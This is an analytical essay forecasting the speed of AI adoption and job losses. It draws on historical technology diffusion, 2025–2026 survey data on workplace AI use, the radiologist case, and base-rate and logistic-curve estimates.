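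The adoption studies also don't measure what happens to workers. Fink and colleagues date the arrival of tractors in 86 countries, but their data cover machines, not farmhands. Hybrid corn changed the seed farmers planted and didn't directly replace any workers. Grübler's most vivid example of substitution involves horses rather than workers. The 20 million horses used for transport in the United States practically disappeared from the roads in less than three decades. Testing a claim about jobs requires counts of workers before and after the machine arrived, like those for telephone operators.

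## What the record implies for the speed of AI adoption

Past technologies took anywhere from about four years to almost seventy to spread through one country, so a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any view of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will spread. Disagreements about its speed are mostly about which past causes of delay still apply. For example, people had to rework the billing systems around dial telephone switches, but AI can sometimes rewrite the systems around it.

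### Decades, years or something in between

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply a small effect. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that this is because the speed of human and organizational change limits the pace more than progress in the technology does.

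The thesis is about how organizations absorb AI, so one good or bad model is weak evidence about it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that readers whom the model had nudged toward the thesis might not have understood it. By July 2026 the thesis had an exception. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The exception makes the forecast more careful but harder to refute. "Over decades" is a gradual claim without a date, so under the ten-year rule it could fail before April 2035. If it failed because of self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point to the exception.

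People who expect much faster change think AI can do a good part of the adapting itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company would onboard like a new hire. Companies would have little to reorganize, and AI's economic value might jump. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research during 2027, with superhuman systems soon afterward. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. If it does, theahura argues, no jobs will remain, and developers can already fill gaps in AI's abilities by paying people for recordings of a task and training on them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*,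 another reply, suggests that the Princeton essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

That last point explains why people believe something but has no bearing on whether it is correct. Theahura's question is better, but answering it would show only what employers could eventually automate, not how long they would take. Ayres and Miller's 1982 estimate of what robots could do was plausible, but two decades later factories had used less than a third of that potential. Narayanan himself replies that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

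AI could do some of the adapting that a new technology requires, but not all of it. Dial telephone service required new numbers, billing methods, directories and lessons for the public, as well as rewiring, new telephones and regulators' permission. Today's AI could do most of the first four, but installing equipment and getting permission would still have taken people and time. Offices have much less to install than telephone companies did, so AI could do a larger share of the adapting there, but somebody with authority still has to approve the change and take responsibility for it.

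Others expect AI to change a great deal, but over a long time. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a compounding revolution that is less than five years old and could take a century. He compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution, but says that most people have gained no very tangible new goods from it and that society resists change more than it used to. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if the view of AI as "normal" technology allows for systems that can replace people in much of their work within a few decades, it describes a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over muscle work but left people with brain work.

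### What the surveys ask

Adoption figures for AI in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, and nearly all of the difference came from what the surveys asked. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared four of these figures. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI accounted for 78% of employment, and firms that had adopted generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, accounted for 54%. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

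That last survey is by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have polled Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share saying yes rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share of people using it either for work or outside work rose from 45% to 62% over the same period.

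The pattern did not hold in the next survey round, when the share of workers using generative AI at work fell almost five points in three months, to 40.5% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Use for any purpose fell by only one point. The drop in work use may be real, or the sample may have been unusual.

People recently read too much into such a dip. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large companies seemed to be falling. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. By then, use among firms with 250 or more employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

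The Census Bureau has changed its question about businesses' AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and by the end about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Under the November 2025 wording, the share rose from 17.3% of businesses that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40% of businesses in the information sector and 14% in retail used AI in the spring.

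Workers report more AI use than businesses do. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* counts employees who use AI in their role at least a few times a year.

| Source and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard University, August 2026 | Uses generative AI for their job | 40.5% of workers |
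| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Has used AI at work for one of 11 tasks | 55% of workers |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% of employees |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Uses AI at work daily | 16% of employees |
| Kent Applied, October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% of businesses |

The historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds the adoption of generative AI normal to the point of being boring. The tracker's team would probably describe it differently, since by their comparison generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Both descriptions can be true, because many people can adopt a technology quickly but use it only a little.

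In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But in fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who performed the task used AI for it, and that share did not exceed 70% for any task.

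### Hours and jobs

By the tracker's estimate, AI use took up 5.3% of American work hours in August 2026 and saved 2.1%. Nordqvist's (2026) *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* put the May figures at 6.3% and 2.2%. In a 40-hour week, 2.1% is 50 minutes per worker, or about two hours for each person who uses AI. If employers used all the saved time to cut jobs, they would need 2.1% fewer workers for the same output. If a tenth of workers leave each year, ordinary departures would produce that reduction in about eleven weeks.

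Employers report that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% said AI had decreased it, and two years later 2.0% did, with slightly more reporting an increase both times (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. Executives know their own plans, but companies that buy automation have a poor record of predicting what will come of it, as General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots showed.

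Averages across all workers could hide losses among new ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect in Danish records, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Both findings can be right, since the countries, ages and comparisons differ. The American pattern resembles the dial cutovers, after which young women stopped finding work as operators, although older operators lost out too.

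### Where use is nearly complete

AI companies are far ahead of everyone else in adopting AI, especially for programming. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that figure from the company's securities filing. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Computer programmers nationwide come closest, with about 80% using AI on the job, but that figure includes anyone who uses it at all and doesn't measure how much of the code it writes. Among American firms using generative AI, only 13% named coding as one of its biggest uses.

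In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At Anthropic, this came true at most about a year late. Nobody has measured the share for the world's software, but low rates of use outside technology companies make it very unlikely that it reached 90% by September 2025.

One of the main questions is whether these companies show what other workplaces will look like in a few years. Iowa's corn farmers were a good guide to other farmers, who followed once suitable seed existed. But programmers at AI companies build the tool, know its faults and can run tests that catch many mistakes within seconds. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants have none of these advantages, and they use AI at a rate of 16.8%, against the 61% that researchers would predict from their tasks. Privacy rules and the harm errors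 can do probably explain much of this gap. But computer repairers and special education teachers use AI about twice as much as predicted, so the obstacles differ a good deal from job to job.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

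The claim about ability is hard to score because "better" depends on the task. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its system beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, AI support cut the number of scan readings by 44% without missing more cancers. But Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By that figure, software that read every image perfectly would still leave radiologists with almost two-thirds of their work.

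The advice about jobs was wrong. Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, or growth of about 5% a year. Demand also appears strong nationally. Mousa reports a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, high vacancy rates, and average pay 48% higher than in 2015. A doctor who began the usual five years of training in 2016 would have finished just as Hinton's first deadline passed, when radiologists were in short supply.

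Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. Nobody can score his claim about direction because it has no date. Radiologists usually reply that those who use AI will replace those who don't, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford wrote in 2019. Nobody can score that prediction either, because it also has no date. It can't fail the ten-year test before 2029, and it would be true even if the number of radiologists halved.

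### Turning the tally into a base rate

A simple way to get a probability from a small record is to add one success and one failure to it:

(right + 1) / (total + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Three successes out of three then give an estimate of 80%, which avoids the absurd certainty of 100%.

Of the 13 dated claims of gradual automation that have a verdict, four were right. Assuming a uniform prior, the estimated rate at which such claims prove right is 5/15, or 33%, with a 95% range of 13% to 58%. If we add the vague claims and count "not refuted" as right, 11 of 25 succeeded, which raises the estimate to 44%, with a range of 27% to 63%. Both ranges are too narrow because the claims are not independent.

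The tally measures how often people's stated dates held, so it would be a mistake to stop at giving Narayanan and Kapoor a one-in-three chance. In three of the nine failures, the forecaster predicted gradual change and it took even longer than predicted. Even Vauclain spoke more than two decades before diesels outnumbered steam engines.

Two other records are more relevant to whether AI will take ten years or more to spread. All four machines with a measured spreading time took at least ten years, so the rule of succession gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, with a range of 48% to 99%. Adding hybrid corn in Iowa, which spread in under five years, would lower the 83% to 71%. The other record concerns jobs. In five of the six occupations examined closely, all but the boilermakers, turnover of a tenth a year could have absorbed the national losses. The same rule gives 6/8, or 75%, with a range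 of 42% to 96%.

### Fitting a curve to Gallup's numbers

The other way to forecast is to extrapolate from AI adoption so far. Gallup asks employees the same question each quarter, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports the answers for August 2025. The table uses a logistic curve fitted to those answers and the ones for August 2026, assuming that every employee eventually uses AI. Daily use rose from 10% to 16% of employees, so the ratio of users to non-users rose from 10/90 to 16/84. The natural logarithm of that ratio rose by 0.54 in one year, which gives a k of 0.54 and a spreading time of 4.4/0.54, or about eight years.

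| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | k | Years from 10% to 90% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% | 0.32 | 14 | 2033 |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | 0.45 | 10 | 2033 |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 0.54 | 8 | 2033 |

Among the same employees over the same year, adoption was gradual for occasional use, fast for daily use and borderline for weekly use. The agreement on 2033 is a coincidence, and the dates are sensitive to small changes in the data. Because Gallup rounds to whole percentages, the daily figure could be anywhere between seven and ten years. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports 52%, 30% and 15% for occasional, weekly and daily use in the survey round in between, so there was no sudden jump that would distort the fit.

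The assumed final share matters more. If occasional use levels off at 60% of employees, its spreading time drops from 14 years to about five. There is some reason to suspect a ceiling below 100%, because the 14-year curve, extended backwards, passes 10% in 2019. That is three years before ChatGPT came out, so actual use must have climbed faster at first and then slowed.

In another survey, the work series by Bick and colleagues implies a spreading time of about 15 years if the fit runs from August 2024 to May 2026. Extending the fit by one quarter, to include the fall to 40.5%, raises the estimate to 28 years.

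The third measure is the share of businesses that no longer employ people for work that AI does. The nearest figure is the Census share reporting a decrease in employment. It fell between the two rounds, so k is negative and the curve never reaches 10%. These percentages probably refer only to businesses that use AI, since 5.4% reported some change in the first round, when only about 5% used it. If so, the share of all businesses cutting jobs because of AI rose from about 0.13% to 0.2% on the old definition of use, or to 0.36% on the broader one. The spreading time is then 20 years on the old definition and nine on the broader one, and the share reaches 10% in about 2044 or 2032. These shares are too small to support a forecast. They also count only cuts in the past six months, so a steady share could still add up to many businesses over time.

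### Reasons to adjust the base rate

Most office workers already have the computer they need to use AI. In the Census survey, 64% of businesses using AI had changed nothing in order to use it, whereas the price of a robot was less than half the total cost of installing it. This ease of installation is the strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster than the machines in the base rate, and it helps explain why so many people have tried it.

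Falling AI prices matter less than they seem to for ordinary tasks. If AI saves half an hour of a $40-an-hour worker's time for 50 cents, making it free raises the saving from $19.50 to $20. Cheaper AI matters more for long jobs that use hours of computing, and for products that companies could not otherwise afford to offer.

Machines that can do many tasks weaken interdependence, the main cause of AT&T's delay in automating. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a telephone company with ten activities needs 11 machines for full automation. If that saves 0.20 on each activity, or 2.0 in total, it pays only if each machine costs less than about 0.18. A single machine that could do all 11 tasks would pay at any price below 2.0. Learning also carries over between tasks, since workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their work.

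Unreliable results reduce the time AI saves, because workers have to check them and redo the bad ones. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 5 minutes to request and 15 to check, and one result in five is so bad that the worker has to redo the task by hand. The average is 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes, so AI saves 28 minutes instead of the 55 it would save without checking or redoing. Halving the errors would save another 6 minutes, but safely skipping the checks would save another 15. Trust therefore saves more time than a modest gain in accuracy, but it takes a long clean record to earn, as it has for robotaxis.

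Mousa reports that some malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed. Rules like this keep a person in the job even when the software is good, much as the 1937 agreement kept firemen on diesel locomotives. Such rules can also change quickly, as the firemen's did in 1963.

Companies that adopt a technology without changing how they work can start using it quickly but see small effects, like the factory owners who attached electric motors to their old shafts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) is the best evidence that larger effects come with reorganization. Firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report job cuts, while workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link of its own to cuts. This is a correlation in one survey, and firms already planning cuts may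 also be more likely to reorganize. But it fits the older cases, and only 15% of the businesses using AI had built new workflows.

Past machines give a base rate of 83%, or odds of five to one, for the claim that daily use of AI at work will need ten years or more to go from 10% to 90% of its final share. However, the Gallup curve points to eight years, and most employers have nothing to install. I judge this evidence to be about four times as likely if the true time is under ten years as if it is longer, which lowers the odds to five to four, or 56%. I chose four because two survey rounds are thin evidence but the absence of equipment is a real difference. A factor of two would leave 71%, and a factor of ten only 33%.

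For jobs, the important number is p, the probability that theahura's scenario happens within ten years. In that scenario, AI can do nearly all work and most of the adapting too, so job losses outpace turnover. If it doesn't happen, the record's 75% applies, so the chance that job losses stay gradual is 0.75 × (1 − p).

| p | Chance that national job losses stay gradual |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 53% |
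| 50% | 38% |

We can't estimate p from past automation, because none of the machines in the record could do most of the work in the economy. The 75% describes only national totals, so a single call center that switches to AI could still lose most of its jobs in a month.
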